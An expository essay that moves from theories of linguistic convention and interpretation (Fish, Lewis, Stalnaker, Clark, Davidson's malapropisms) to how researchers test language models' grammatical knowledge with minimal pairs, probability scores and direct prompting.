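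Stanley Fish drew a more radical conclusion from a classroom trick described in *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980). In 1971 he had left a reading assignment on the blackboard, a column of linguists' surnames that included Jacobs, Rosenbaum, Levin and Thorne. He drew a frame around it, added a page number, and told his next class, who were studying seventeenth-century religious verse, that it was a poem of that kind. The students connected Jacobs with Jacob's ladder, Rosenbaum (German for "rose tree") with the Virgin Mary, and Thorne with the crown of thorns. Fish argued that they produced the poetic features themselves because they already believed the text was a poem. In his view, readers belong to an "interpretive community", a group that shares strategies for reading, and these strategies make the text what it is.

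Culler and Fish agree that readers need training in common conventions, but they disagree over how much the words contribute. The trick shows that students can make a religious poem out of unpromising material when a professor tells them to. But they got the crown of thorns from "Thorne", and it is hard to see how they would have got it from "Smith". Fish can reply that the pun exists only for readers who have learned to look for puns. Still, if the readers and their training stay the same, changing the words should change which readings come easily. Culler's account gives us reason to expect this, while Fish's alone gives no reason to expect it or rule it out.

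### Conventions and common ground

Neither of them said exactly what makes something a convention. David Lewis, a student of Quine's, had done so in *Convention* (1969), starting from game theory's coordination problems. In one of his examples, two people's phone call is cut off. They can reconnect only if one calls back and the other waits, because if both call, both find the line busy. Neither minds who does which. In Oberlin, Ohio, where calls used to be cut off automatically after three minutes, the custom was for the original caller to call back.

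Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, describe convention in Lewis's sense as a social competence for solving such problems, one that rests on people's knowledge and experience of each other. The definition itself, which Lepore and Ludwig, in *The Reality of Language*, reproduce in full, concerns a regularity *R* in the behaviour of a population in a situation that keeps recurring. *R* is a convention if the following are true, and common knowledge in the population, in almost every instance of the situation:

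- almost everyone conforms to *R*;
- almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform to *R*;
- almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about how people's actions should combine;
- almost everyone wants any further person to conform to *R*, as long as almost everyone does;
- almost everyone would want any further person to conform to some alternative *R*′ instead, if almost everyone conformed to *R*′.

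The last condition makes conventions arbitrary. English speakers use "key" for keys because other English speakers do, and they would use "Schlüssel" just as happily if everyone around them did. Lewis supported this account with argument and everyday examples rather than fieldwork. He wanted to show that expectations can sustain a practice that nobody ever agreed to. This matters for language because people would already have needed a language to agree on one.

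Common ground belongs to the people in one conversation and changes with each remark, whereas Lewis's conventions belong to a whole population. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used the term for what the parties to a conversation accept for its purposes, believe that they all accept, believe that they all believe that they accept, and so on. He pictured it as the set of possible situations that the parties have not yet ruled out. A speaker who says "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" takes for granted that there is a cabinet with keys. If the hearer accepts the remark, they both rule out the situations in which the keys are elsewhere. Stalnaker's evidence was that the same sentence can be natural or odd depending on what the parties already take for granted.

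The psychologist Herbert Clark, working with Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, measured common ground as it grew in an experiment published in 1986. One person described twelve abstract figures to a partner, who couldn't see them and had to put a second set in the same order. Each pair did this six times, and the describers went from about 41 words per figure to about 8. For example, a long description of someone who seemed to be skating with both arms out became "the ice skater". Clark distinguished this personal common ground, which comes from shared experience, from communal common ground, which people can presume because they belong to the same nation, profession or other group. A novelist and a stranger who reads her book share almost only the communal kind, which would include Culler's conventions.

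### Must people learn the conventions in advance?

These accounts lend themselves to an argument that the philosopher Donald Davidson attacked. Davidson, in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), was concerned with what he called first meaning, the meaning that a speaker intends a hearer to grasp before any irony or metaphor that builds on it. The argument runs:

1. A hearer understands an utterance only if she interprets it as the speaker intended.
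2. People understand sentences they have never heard before, so they must have a systematic method for getting from the words and structure of a sentence to its meaning.
3. They succeed regularly only if speaker and hearer apply the same method to the speaker's words.
4. They can apply the same method only if both learned it, as a set of conventions, before the conversation.
5. So communication requires conventions that speaker and hearer share and have learned in advance.

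Davidson accepted the first three premises, with some qualifications, and rejected the fourth. His title comes from Mrs Malaprop in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. A hearer who knows standard English is ready to take this as a remark about disordered inscriptions on tombs. He understands her at once, though, because that reading makes no sense and similar-sounding words do. To describe what happens, Davidson distinguished two theories, by which he meant descriptions of how someone interprets words, not beliefs that people consciously hold.

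| | Prior theory | Passing theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Hearer** | How he is prepared to interpret the speaker | How he does interpret her |
| **Speaker** | What she believes the hearer's prior theory to be | The theory she intends him to use |

Communication succeeds when the passing theories match. Mrs Malaprop and her hearer end up with the same passing theory, in which "epitaph" means epithet, although their prior theories differed. Nobody taught the hearer this use of "epitaph", and it may never come up again. So they did not learn in advance the theory they share, and their prior theories did not need to match.

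Davidson speaks of a whole theory because a new meaning spreads through the language. A hearer who understands Mrs Malaprop's "epitaph" will also know what she means if she adds that polite people use no epitaphs, or that every epitaph she knows is rude. He thought such adjustments were normal, since every new nickname, visitor or baby adds a name to the vocabulary people need.

But speakers can't mean whatever they like. Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty says "glory" and claims to mean "a nice knockdown argument," but he can't have meant that, because he knows Alice has no way to tell. When a critic accused the philosopher Keith Donnellan of holding Humpty Dumpty's theory of meaning, Donnellan published a reply and remarked in it that he could end with "There's glory for you" and be understood. Davidson agreed, because by then Donnellan's readers had the clues they needed.

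A defender of the fourth premise might make a more modest claim, such as that all speakers of English share a core grammar. Davidson replied that a core grammar is not enough to interpret anyone's words, and that it may not be the same in everyone. He cited a study by Haber, who asked people to form plurals of unfamiliar words. People who seemed to speak exactly the same dialect handled these words differently, as if each had a core system and some private strategies for the cases it did not cover. Davidson noted that other researchers dispute the result. He concluded that "there is no such thing as a language", not in the sense that many philosophers and linguists have given the word, and that no clear boundary separates knowing a language from knowing one's way around the world.

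Davidson's theories describe what an interpreter can do. He denied that they were claims about how the brain works, and he thought it added nothing to say that some mechanism must correspond to them. But Evans held that a speaker's internal states determine which theory is true of that speaker.

### What the critics kept

Dummett, who debated Davidson for years, asked how such ordinary facts could lead to such a conclusion. Lepore and Ludwig answer that Davidson was rejecting an unusually demanding idea of a language, as a set of conventions that people master beforehand and whose mastery is both necessary and sufficient for interpreting other speakers. Malapropisms show that it is not sufficient. By 1994 Dummett had conceded that a shared language is neither necessary nor sufficient for communication, and said he had never thought otherwise. Lepore and Ludwig doubt that any reasonably sophisticated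 philosopher or linguist ever did.

Philosophers disagree about whether people could communicate without prior conventions. Davidson called knowledge of conventions a crutch that people cannot do without in practice but could have done without in theory. Lepore and Ludwig agree that conventions are unnecessary in theory, since two gods who each knew all of the other's dispositions to use words could talk without any history of usage. But human beings have to infer these dispositions from the past behaviour of the speaker or her community. Even a linguist studying an undescribed language works by discovering regularities in how its speakers use it. *Temperate Semantic Conventionalism*, which defends a moderate version of the conventional view, similarly finds a good case that conventions are insufficient but rejects the argument that they are unnecessary.

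Mrs Malaprop's hearer can work out that she means "epithets" when she says "epitaphs" because he already knows both words and understands the rest of her sentence. So the fourth premise is false as stated, but a weaker one still holds, that people must already share enough to work out the rest. A reader probably has to share more with a writer than a listener does with a speaker. Clark's partners could ask questions and offer their own descriptions, while someone reading a dead author has to make all the adjustments herself.

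Armstrong (2016), in *The problem of lexical innovation*, keeps more of the conventional view by allowing conventions to form during a conversation. In one example, a post office clerk with an oddly shaped ruler on the counter says, "Let me measure the volume of your package with a koba." The customer has never heard the word but understands it, and both now expect "koba" to mean the same thing next time. Armstrong argues that this is enough for a convention, since Lewis's theory depends on the commitment to repeat a solution, even if that commitment is recent. Lewis himself allowed that a convention might last only a few minutes between two people. "The ice skater" in Clark's experiment seems to be such a convention.

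New words like these seem to change conventional meaning, so hearers do more than infer what the speaker is hinting at. Armstrong considers the sentence "Bea managed to houdini her way out of her cell". If the new meaning of "houdini" were only a hint, it should disappear when the sentence becomes part of a longer one. But someone who says that Alf, her guard, will lose his job if Bea managed to houdini her way out is saying that his job depends on whether she escaped in that way.

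Armstrong also thinks that Davidson made innovation look too easy. Everyone can guess what it means to say that a student offered "to car me home", but the phrase is odd because English already has the verb "drive". Davidson found most of Carroll's "Jabberwocky" intelligible on first hearing, but Armstrong doubts that anyone who hears "All mimsy were the borogoves" for the first time can tell what it means, because too few of the words have a history of use. Prior conventions explain both cases, but Davidson's account, as Armstrong reads it, does not.

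Armstrong's theory does not cover Mrs Malaprop. She intended to use her words in the conventional way and failed, so in his view she meant "epithets" but her words did not. *Malapropism* defends a principle with a similar result, that a speaker says something only if she means it and her words can mean it. *Systematic Meaning and Linguistic Diversity* (1998) goes further than Davidson and argues that malapropisms and slips of the tongue undermine all systematic theories of meaning, including the ones he continued to use. For a test of understanding, it matters little whether the meaning is credited to Mrs Malaprop or to her words, since on either view the hearer takes her to be talking about epithets.

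Children are a harder case for anyone who puts convention first. A child starts with no linguistic conventions and has to learn them from people who already use them, so it seems she must sometimes grasp what an adult means before she knows the relevant convention. Harris's *Intentionalism versus The New Conventionalism* lists the acquisition of conventions among four phenomena that conventional accounts struggle to explain, along with ambiguity, indirect communication, and communication by wholly unconventional means. In *Convention, Intention, and the Conversational Record*, Simons (2016) argues from evidence on language acquisition that a speaker's intentions are more basic than conventions. This is compatible with the weaker premise about adults, who have had years to learn the conventions.

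### Do native speakers know the same grammar?

Other evidence besides Haber's plurals supports Davidson's suspicion that grammars vary. Chipere's *Real Language Users* collects experiments, nearly all from the 1960s to the 1990s, in which native speakers differed in about a dozen respects, including which sentences they judged grammatical, how they interpreted new compound nouns, and how well they coped with ambiguous sentence structure. Several studies linked grammatical skill to education. In Chipere's own experiment, highly educated people who had learned English as a foreign language could do better on difficult English sentences than native speakers with less schooling.

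Chipere argues that psychologists had tended to miss such differences because they recruited university students and counted the remaining variation between them as statistical error. In designing their studies this way, they assumed from the start that everybody has the same competence. Chomsky was less sure of this than many of his followers. In 1980 he allowed that people with different levels of education might have different knowledge of their language, and that some complex structures might never develop in many people.

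The standard defence is that people share a grammar and differ in memory. Chomsky's phrase about the man, the boy and the students was supposed to be hard because it overloads memory. But Stolz reported in 1967 that some people who failed with such sentences could not relate them to what they knew of English, and that they improved with training. Chipere takes this to mean that they lacked grammatical knowledge. Training might also have helped them use their memory better, and Chipere's review cites evidence that people's working memory for a subject improves as they become skilled in it. These studies don't separate the two explanations, but they do mean that a researcher can't blame memory before finding out what the person knows.

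Many of the constructions in this research are rare or complicated, so nearly everyone may still have the rule that gives "The keys are" despite the differences. A writer and her readers may share the basics but differ on a long sentence with one clause nested inside another. For such sentences, there is no single answer to what "speakers of English" know, so a theorist has to say which speakers the account is about.

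### What an account has to predict

The theorist must also say what the account excludes. A grammar excludes every string its rules do not derive. Culler's conventions must likewise exclude some readings, and "look for significance" does not, because an ingenious reader can find significance in almost anything.

Such an account would have to specify which texts are well formed as poems or stories. For Fish's column of surnames, the theorist should decide before the class meets whether it qualifies, and whether the frame and the teacher's announcement make a difference. The account would also have to specify which readings are available. For the three lines about the keys, these might include the neglected secret and the departure from home. Finally, it would have to exclude some readings that easily come to mind. If Culler is right about metaphor, trained readers should reject an interpretation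 in which the keys represent knowledge but the cabinet is only a piece of furniture, even when someone suggests it to them.

By Davidson's argument, readers who understand a strange use of a word only after a page of clues may have worked it out as they read, so their success is no evidence that they already knew a convention for it. A test of prior knowledge therefore has to leave the clues out, or vary them and measure how much the readings change. All of these predictions concern responses to texts, so researchers can test them on a language model as well as on students.

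## Testing grammatical knowledge by what a model finds probable

A grammar sorts strings of words into those that are sentences of a language and those that are not, while a language model gives every string a probability. The simplest test of a model's grammar would be to check whether it gives sentences higher probabilities than other strings. Chomsky had argued in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), however, that being grammatical and being probable are different things. English speakers accept "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical, although it makes no sense, and reject the same words in the opposite order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". In 1957 nobody was likely to say or write either string, so likelihood could not explain why people judged them differently. Chomsky predicted that if we ranked all strings of a given length by how well they fit the statistics of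 English, grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be mixed throughout the list.

His argument counts against reading grammaticality off such a list, but it leaves room for comparing the two strings in his example with each other. They contain the same words, and a model may make one far more probable than the other even if both probabilities are tiny. (Chomsky's own sentence is no longer a fair test, because it became famous and now occurs in many texts that a model may have learned from.)

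### Comparing sentences in pairs

Most tests of grammar on language models use minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". Length, topic and nearly all the words are the same, so they can't explain a difference in probability. The model scores a point for each pair in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

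Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, explain how a controlled comparison can isolate one piece of grammar. They start from "The old man the walls", an odd but grammatical sentence in which old people man the walls. Most readers take "man" for a noun and get stuck at "the walls", which doesn't happen with "The old manned the walls". Let *C* be the words before "the walls", and let *X* be the property that the last of these words is the main verb. Then

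P(the walls | *C*) = P(the walls | *X*, *C*) P(*X* | *C*) + P(the walls | not *X*, *C*) P(not *X* | *C*)

The last term is close to zero, because "the walls" is very unlikely to come next unless a verb came before it. P(the walls | *X*, *C*) is about the same for both sentences, because they differ only in tense once *X* is given. The difference in surprisal therefore depends mainly on P(*X* | *C*), the probability, given the earlier words, that "man" or "manned" is the verb. If a network has learned that "The old man" is ambiguous, "the walls" should have a higher surprisal after "The old man" than after "The old manned".

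A network might get one such comparison right because of the particular words, so Wilcox and colleagues use suites of typically 20 to 40 items with the same structure. They tested GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on these suites. One suite tests whether a full stop is more surprising after "As the doctor studied the book", which needs another clause, than after "The doctor studied the book". GPT-2 got 95.7 per cent of these comparisons right. It got 85.7 per cent right for sentences with one clause nested inside another, where "The painting that the artist who lived long ago painted deteriorated" should be more probable than the version that ends "deteriorated painted". It did worse on some rarer constructions, such as "I know what you burned after reading yesterday", where "what" is the object of both "burned" and "reading".

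The standard collection of minimal pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, covering 12 areas of English grammar. A program generated the pairs from templates written by experts. The examples below come from *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase's (2026) version of the benchmark.

| What the pair tests | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
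|---|---|---|
| Agreement of "this" or "these" with a noun | Victoria finds this book. | Victoria finds these book. |
| Which verbs have a passive | Andrea isn't avoided by Irene. | Andrea isn't responded by Irene. |
| What "herself" can refer to | This ex-husband feels the daughter would conduct herself. | The daughter feels this ex-husband would conduct herself. |

Templates produce some strange sentences, so Warstadt and colleagues checked a sample of the pairs by collecting 20 human judgements on each. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark for Romanian, reports that a majority of these judgements matched the intended answer on 96.4 per cent of the pairs, and that individual judgements matched it 88.6 per cent of the time. A model that scored well above 90 per cent would therefore match the intended answers more often than a typical person does.

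In 2020 models did well on agreement and less well on subtler matters, such as which verbs take an object. GPT-2 was among the stronger models of that period. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters, on BLiMP and similar English collections, and found accuracy of around 80 per cent. In September 2026 White and Arase found an average of 79.7 per cent on the original BLiMP for seven base models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Base models have been trained on text but have not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. So years of growth in model size have barely improved this score, although models became far more capable over the same period. Either the remaining errors are hard to train away or the score measures something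 besides grammar, and White and Arase have evidence for the latter.

### Rare words and odd sentences

White and Arase rebuilt all 67 sets three times, with common, rare and very rare words. The rarest version contains pairs like "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" and "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman". They also checked how often related words in each sentence, such as a verb and its object, occur together in a large corpus of American English. In the original BLiMP, 9.3 per cent of these combinations were missing from the corpus, compared with 86.3 per cent in the rarest version. This comes close to running Chomsky's thought experiment on tens of thousands of sentences. All the models gave the rare sentences much lower probabilities, but average accuracy was still 76.0 per cent. Familiar word combinations can therefore explain only a small part of the score.

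Accuracy fell only slightly on average, but it changed more on some sets of sentences, in both directions. It fell by about 14 points on one set of passives, presumably because a model needs to have seen a verb often enough to learn whether it takes an object. But it rose by about 9 points on agreement across a relative clause that contains a distracting noun. In one item with common words, the grammatical sentence is "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", and the ungrammatical version has "have" in place of "has". "Sergeants have" is a plausible sequence, which favours the wrong answer. In the version with the rarest words, the nearby noun is "zombis", and "zombis have" is a much less familiar sequence. Removing this distraction seems to let the agreement rule determine the answer more often.

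People find the rare words difficult too. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from some of the sets. On the sets where models had declined, their share of correct choices fell from 97.7 per cent with common words to 87.7 per cent with very rare ones, and they said more often that they couldn't decide. Some of the models' decline must therefore come from unclear pairs. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two of the three judges had answered as intended, the models' decline shrank but didn't disappear.

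Using a language model to weed out bad items costs less than paying people, but *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports a problem with it. The three commercial models tested as checkers flagged few of the pairs that people rejected. The pairs they did flag tended to be ones that other language models got wrong, so removing them would raise the scores without making the benchmark more accurate.

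Scores also vary a lot by language and construction. *BLiMPPI* (2026) covers polarity items, words like "ever" that need a suitable context such as a negation ("Nobody has ever left", but not "Everybody has ever left"). Six models averaged 87.9 per cent on these in Dutch and 66.7 per cent in Icelandic, compared with 96.3 and 86.4 per cent on an earlier multilingual benchmark. A single "grammar" score averages over rules that a model may have learned to very different degrees.

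### Messages and errors

These results depend on an assumption that researchers had mostly justified informally, that comparing probabilities within a pair reveals something about grammar even though probability and grammaticality are different. Hu and colleagues supplied an argument for it in October 2025. They start from how text comes about. Someone has a message *m* to convey, and either expresses it according to the rules of the language (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* is the sum over all the ways in which it could have arisen:

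P(*s*) = ∑ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) P(*g* | *m*) P(*m*), summed over all messages *m* and both values of *g*

P(*m*) is how likely people are to want to say *m*, P(*g* | *m*) is how likely they are to say it correctly or incorrectly, and P(*s* | *m*, *g*) is how likely they are to produce this particular string. To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, so they count "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as different messages. A string is grammatical if it is the correct wording of some message, and ungrammatical otherwise.

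Their example uses the eight strings that one can build by choosing "The" or "A", then "moon" or "moons", then "emerge" or "emerges". Three of them are grammatical:

- "The moon emerges" (there is one moon, and it emerges)
- "A moon emerges" (some moon or other emerges)
- "The moons emerge" (more than one moon emerges)

The other five, such as "The moon emerge" and "A moons emerges", can only result from an error. On Earth, people talk mostly about the one moon, sometimes about a moon, and rarely about several. Hu and colleagues looked up GPT-2's surprisals for all eight strings. The grammatical strings had lower surprisals on average, but "The moon emerge" was more probable than "The moons emerge". GPT-2 seems to get agreement wrong here.

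A calculation with invented numbers shows why this needn't be so. Suppose that the message is about the one moon with probability 0.90, a moon with probability 0.095 and several moons with probability 0.005. Whatever the message, the writer gets it right 97 per cent of the time. Otherwise she changes exactly one of the three words, and each of the three possible changes has a probability of 1 per cent.

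| String | How it can arise | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.095 × 0.01 | 0.87395 |
| The moons emerge | 0.005 × 0.97 | 0.00485 |
| The moon emerge (ungrammatical) | 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.01 | 0.00905 |

The ungrammatical "The moon emerge" is nearly twice as probable as "The moons emerge", although this imaginary writer follows the rules of English 97 per cent of the time and the calculation has those rules built in. People want to mention the one moon so much more often that their occasional slips outnumber correct sentences about several moons. But "The moon emerges", which has the same message as the slip, is about 97 times as probable as "The moon emerge". Comparing the probabilities of two strings may not reveal the rule unless the strings share a message.

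Hu and colleagues derive this in general form. Let *s* be the correct wording of *m*, let *s*′ be a version with one error, and let *ε* be the small probability of making an error. If no much more probable message lies within easy reach of either string, then approximately

P(*s*) ≈ (1 − *ε*) P(*m*) and P(*s*′) ≈ *ε* *A* P(*m*)

where *A* is a constant that depends on how many different errors are possible and how probable the neighbouring messages are. When one divides P(*s*) by P(*s*′), P(*m*) cancels, and the ratio depends only on how rare errors are. It doesn't matter whether the message is a commonplace or something about colourless green ideas.

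The condition about neighbouring messages matters a great deal. "The moons emerges" is also one change away from "The moon emerges", so in the invented example it is as probable as "The moon emerge", and both are more probable than "The moons emerge". Real writers rarely add an "s" to "moon" by accident, which makes the problem smaller in practice. Still, changing one word isn't enough to make a pair minimal. Hu and colleagues count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" among seven minimal pairs in the example because one change separates them. But they also require that the ungrammatical string very probably be a botched version of the *same* message, and this pair doesn't meet that requirement.

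They give another example with "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". The second is ungrammatical, but "he" is a far more common word than "Cordelia", so a model that gives the second a higher probability may still have learned how "herself" works.

### Three predictions

The formula describes how people produce text. Whether it also describes the probabilities in a trained network has to be tested. Hu and colleagues drew three predictions from it and tested them on about 280,000 existing sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for the English pairs, and a Chinese GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Chinese Llama for the others.

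The first prediction is that the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair are correlated, since both depend on the probability of the message. The correlation should weaken as the sentences differ more in meaning. Hu and colleagues measured this difference with a separate network that turns sentences into vectors. Both parts largely held across models and languages. This is fairly weak support, however, because even a crude model based only on word frequency would give correlated probabilities to two sentences that share all but one of their words.

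The second prediction is that, if the message cancels within a pair, a large difference in log probability should go with a large difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. Hu and colleagues tested this on English sentences that earlier researchers had sampled from articles in *Linguistic Inquiry* and on Chinese sentences from a syntax textbook. Native speakers had already rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. The differences in log probability and in rating correlated in both languages. In English the correlation also weakened for pairs that were further apart in meaning, as predicted, but the Chinese data showed no clear sign of this. There were only 213 Chinese pairs, with a narrower spread of distances in meaning, and the network used to measure those distances may have been less accurate for Chinese.

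*Causal Drawbridges* (2026) provides separate evidence from questions formed out of joined verb phrases. English speakers readily accept some of these questions, such as "What did she go to the shop and buy?", but dislike others, such as "What did she write a letter and buy?". In 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, a measure based on probabilities correlated with speakers' graded judgements at 0.54 to 0.80. The models therefore capture some of the differences in degree that a choice between two sentences misses.

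The third prediction is that probability will separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones poorly when the strings from all the pairs are pooled, as in Chomsky's scattered list. An ungrammatical string will be more probable than a grammatical one whenever its message is more probable by a large enough factor. In the invented example, that factor is about 97. The message about the one moon is 180 times as probable as the one about several, so its ungrammatical string is more probable than the grammatical string about several.

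Hu and colleagues measured separation with a statistic called AUC. If one draws a grammatical and an ungrammatical string at random from the pool, AUC is the chance that the grammatical one has the higher score. It is 0.5 when the scores are useless and 1 when they separate the two kinds perfectly. Apart from raw probability, they tried four scores that correct for such things as length and the frequency of the words. One of the best, the syntactic log-odds ratio or SLOR, averages how much more probable each of the *N* words is in its context than it is in general:

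SLOR(*s*) = (1/*N*) ∑ [log P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁) − log P(*w*ₙ)]

None of the five scores had an AUC above 0.75 when all the English sentences were pooled, although the same models were correct on about 80 per cent of the matched pairs.

### Should there be a threshold?

Evelina Leivada and her colleagues had taken this poor separation as evidence against the models. In two papers from 2024, they pointed out that people can judge whether a single sentence is grammatical without seeing a matched alternative. If a model's probabilities reflect grammar, they argued, grammatical sentences should fall above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it. A model that can succeed only with a carefully chosen partner sentence would then differ from a human speaker in a basic way.

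No threshold on raw probability can separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all strings add up to one, so if an ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a million, at most a million strings can be as probable as that. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, because there is no limit to their length, so nearly all of them must be less probable than this ungrammatical string. The argument applies to every language model, because language models give every string a probability above zero. It would also apply to a perfect statistical description of what English speakers write, including their slips.

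So the failure of a threshold on raw probability isn't evidence of whether a model has learned a grammar. This argument doesn't cover scores like SLOR, which correct for length, and Leivada and her colleagues have a better case there. Hu and colleagues can explain why these scores are bad at separating grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, since differences between messages still affect the scores. But a person can tell that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical despite its improbable message and without a second sentence to compare it with, and none of the five scores gives a model that ability.

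People's judgements of single sentences aren't a pure measure of grammar either. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) points out that speakers can observe only a sentence's acceptability, not its grammaticality. A fair comparison would measure how well human ratings separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the messages vary as widely as they did in the models' test.

The linguist Roni Katzir raised a more general objection in a 2023 paper arguing that large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. He wrote that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to these models. A speaker can judge whether a sentence is grammatical separately from how likely it is, whereas a language model produces a single number that mixes the two. Hu and colleagues reply that a well-designed comparison can still extract information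 about grammar from that number.

This reply shows that minimal pairs are a legitimate test, but it doesn't fully answer Katzir's point. The researchers hold the message constant by choosing the sentences. The terms *m* and *g* belong to a theory of how text arises, and the formula doesn't require the network to represent them separately. A high score on BLiMP is therefore compatible with a network that represents grammaticality separately and with one that doesn't. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), among other studies, uses probes to look for a separate representation inside models.

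### Asking the model

Instead of measuring probabilities, researchers can ask a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical, as linguists ask people. Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Leivada did this with three language models in 2023. They reported that the models had low accuracy, tended to say yes, and changed their answers when asked the same question again. They concluded that the models lacked the stable judgements that human speakers have.

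Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in the same year that such questions underestimate what a model has learned. To answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", a system has to know the grammar, what "grammatical" means and how to answer a question. A model trained on text without the word "grammatical" could learn the same sentence structure but be unable to answer. Hu and Levy found that the models of the time generally did much worse when asked than when tested by probability. In 2024 Hu, Levy and three others returned to the items from Dentella's study, compared probabilities within minimal pairs, and concluded that the models agreed with human judgements on key constructions. Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied that this held the models to an easier standard than the people, who had judged single sentences.

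Larger models have since become much better at judging grammaticality when asked. White and Arase asked models whether each BLiMP-style sentence was grammatically acceptable and recorded the probabilities each model gave to "Yes" and "No". The averages below cover their three rebuilt versions of the benchmark.

| Model | Sentence probability | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3% | 52.9% |
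| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 88.3% |

When asked directly which sentence is grammatical, the small Gemma model does hardly better than chance, as Hu and Levy would have expected, but the larger models now score higher when asked than when their sentence probabilities are compared. Instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, can greatly widen this gap. The tuned 31-billion-parameter Gemma gives the best answers in the study, so it hasn't lost its knowledge of grammar. The probability it assigns to a bare sentence probably now depends heavily on whether the sentence looks like something a chatbot would write. The standard BLiMP score, which is based on these probabilities, is therefore a poor guide to what such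 a model has learned.

These figures don't resolve Leivada's objection, though. White and Arase counted a pair as correct if "Yes" was more probable for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one. A model that favoured "Yes" for every sentence could score 100 per cent, as long as it favoured "Yes" slightly less for the ungrammatical sentence in each pair. The method removes the bias that Dentella and her colleagues found, but it does so by using the comparison that Leivada wanted to avoid.

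Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, did ask for judgments of individual sentences. They gave 16 to o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. It correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones, the opposite bias to the one in 2023. In another test, the model had to sort sentences into four levels of acceptability and put only one of the ten partly acceptable sentences at the right level. Murphy and colleagues conclude that models like this one have not mastered the structure of language.

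The sample is very small, as they acknowledge, and they had no human scores to compare it with. The three sentences that the model wrongly rejected are also unusual. One is "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which is grammatical if Saul is a prize, perhaps a pet. Another is "John likes Mary's picture of himself". Many English speakers would probably hesitate over both, and the prompt asked about "acceptability and grammaticality" together, although sentences like these can be grammatical but seem unacceptable. The errors are better evidence that the model misses unusual readings than that it lacks basic grammar.

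How one tests a model also matters. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) compared sentence probabilities, yes/no questions and a forced choice between two sentences in 17 instruction-tuned models with up to 35 billion parameters. He tested where emphasis belongs rather than grammaticality in the strict sense. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to a friend, and nothing to anyone else, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. His 282 pairs covered this and similar contrasts, with the emphasis marked by capitals, bold type, italics and other means.

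Sentence probabilities were better than chance for every model, and for small models they were the best method. For some larger ones, forced choice did better, scoring up to 95.3 per cent, while yes/no questions generally did worse than forced choice. Pasternak suspected that probabilities were less accurate because chatbots rarely put a word in capitals or bold for no apparent reason, which makes both sentences in a pair unlikely as output. He tested this by surrounding the emphasised word with random strings of punctuation instead of the usual marks. Accuracy fell for both probabilities and forced choice, but more for probabilities, as he had predicted. Yes/no questions were now close to chance. A researcher using only one of these methods could have concluded that the same model had learned a good deal about emphasis or almost nothing, depending on the method.

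The methods may also draw on different knowledge. In 2025, Song, Hu and Mahowald looked for signs that a model's answers about grammar depend on the knowledge behind its own sentence probabilities, and found none. One explanation is that the model answers by recalling facts about English grammar from textbooks. Its answers would then be irrelevant to a theory of competence. Another explanation, from Pasternak, is that judging a sentence in the prompt tests something like comprehension, while sentence probability tests something like production, and a network may use partly different knowledge for each. He also notes that a failure to find a connection is weak evidence that none exists.

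## When errors and successes mislead about what a model knows

Like Chomsky's phrase about the man, the boy and the students, "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, though hardly anyone can follow it at normal speed. The dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. The rule that puts a clause inside a noun phrase has applied twice.

The difficulty comes from the word order. A listener hears three nouns before any verb and then has to match the verbs to the nouns in reverse: "chased" with "dog", "bit" with "cat", "died" with "rat". "The dog chased the cat that bit the rat that died" is easy, although it describes the same events in the same number of clauses. The usual explanation, an overloaded memory, is disputed but has some independent support. A reader with a pencil can work the original sentence out.

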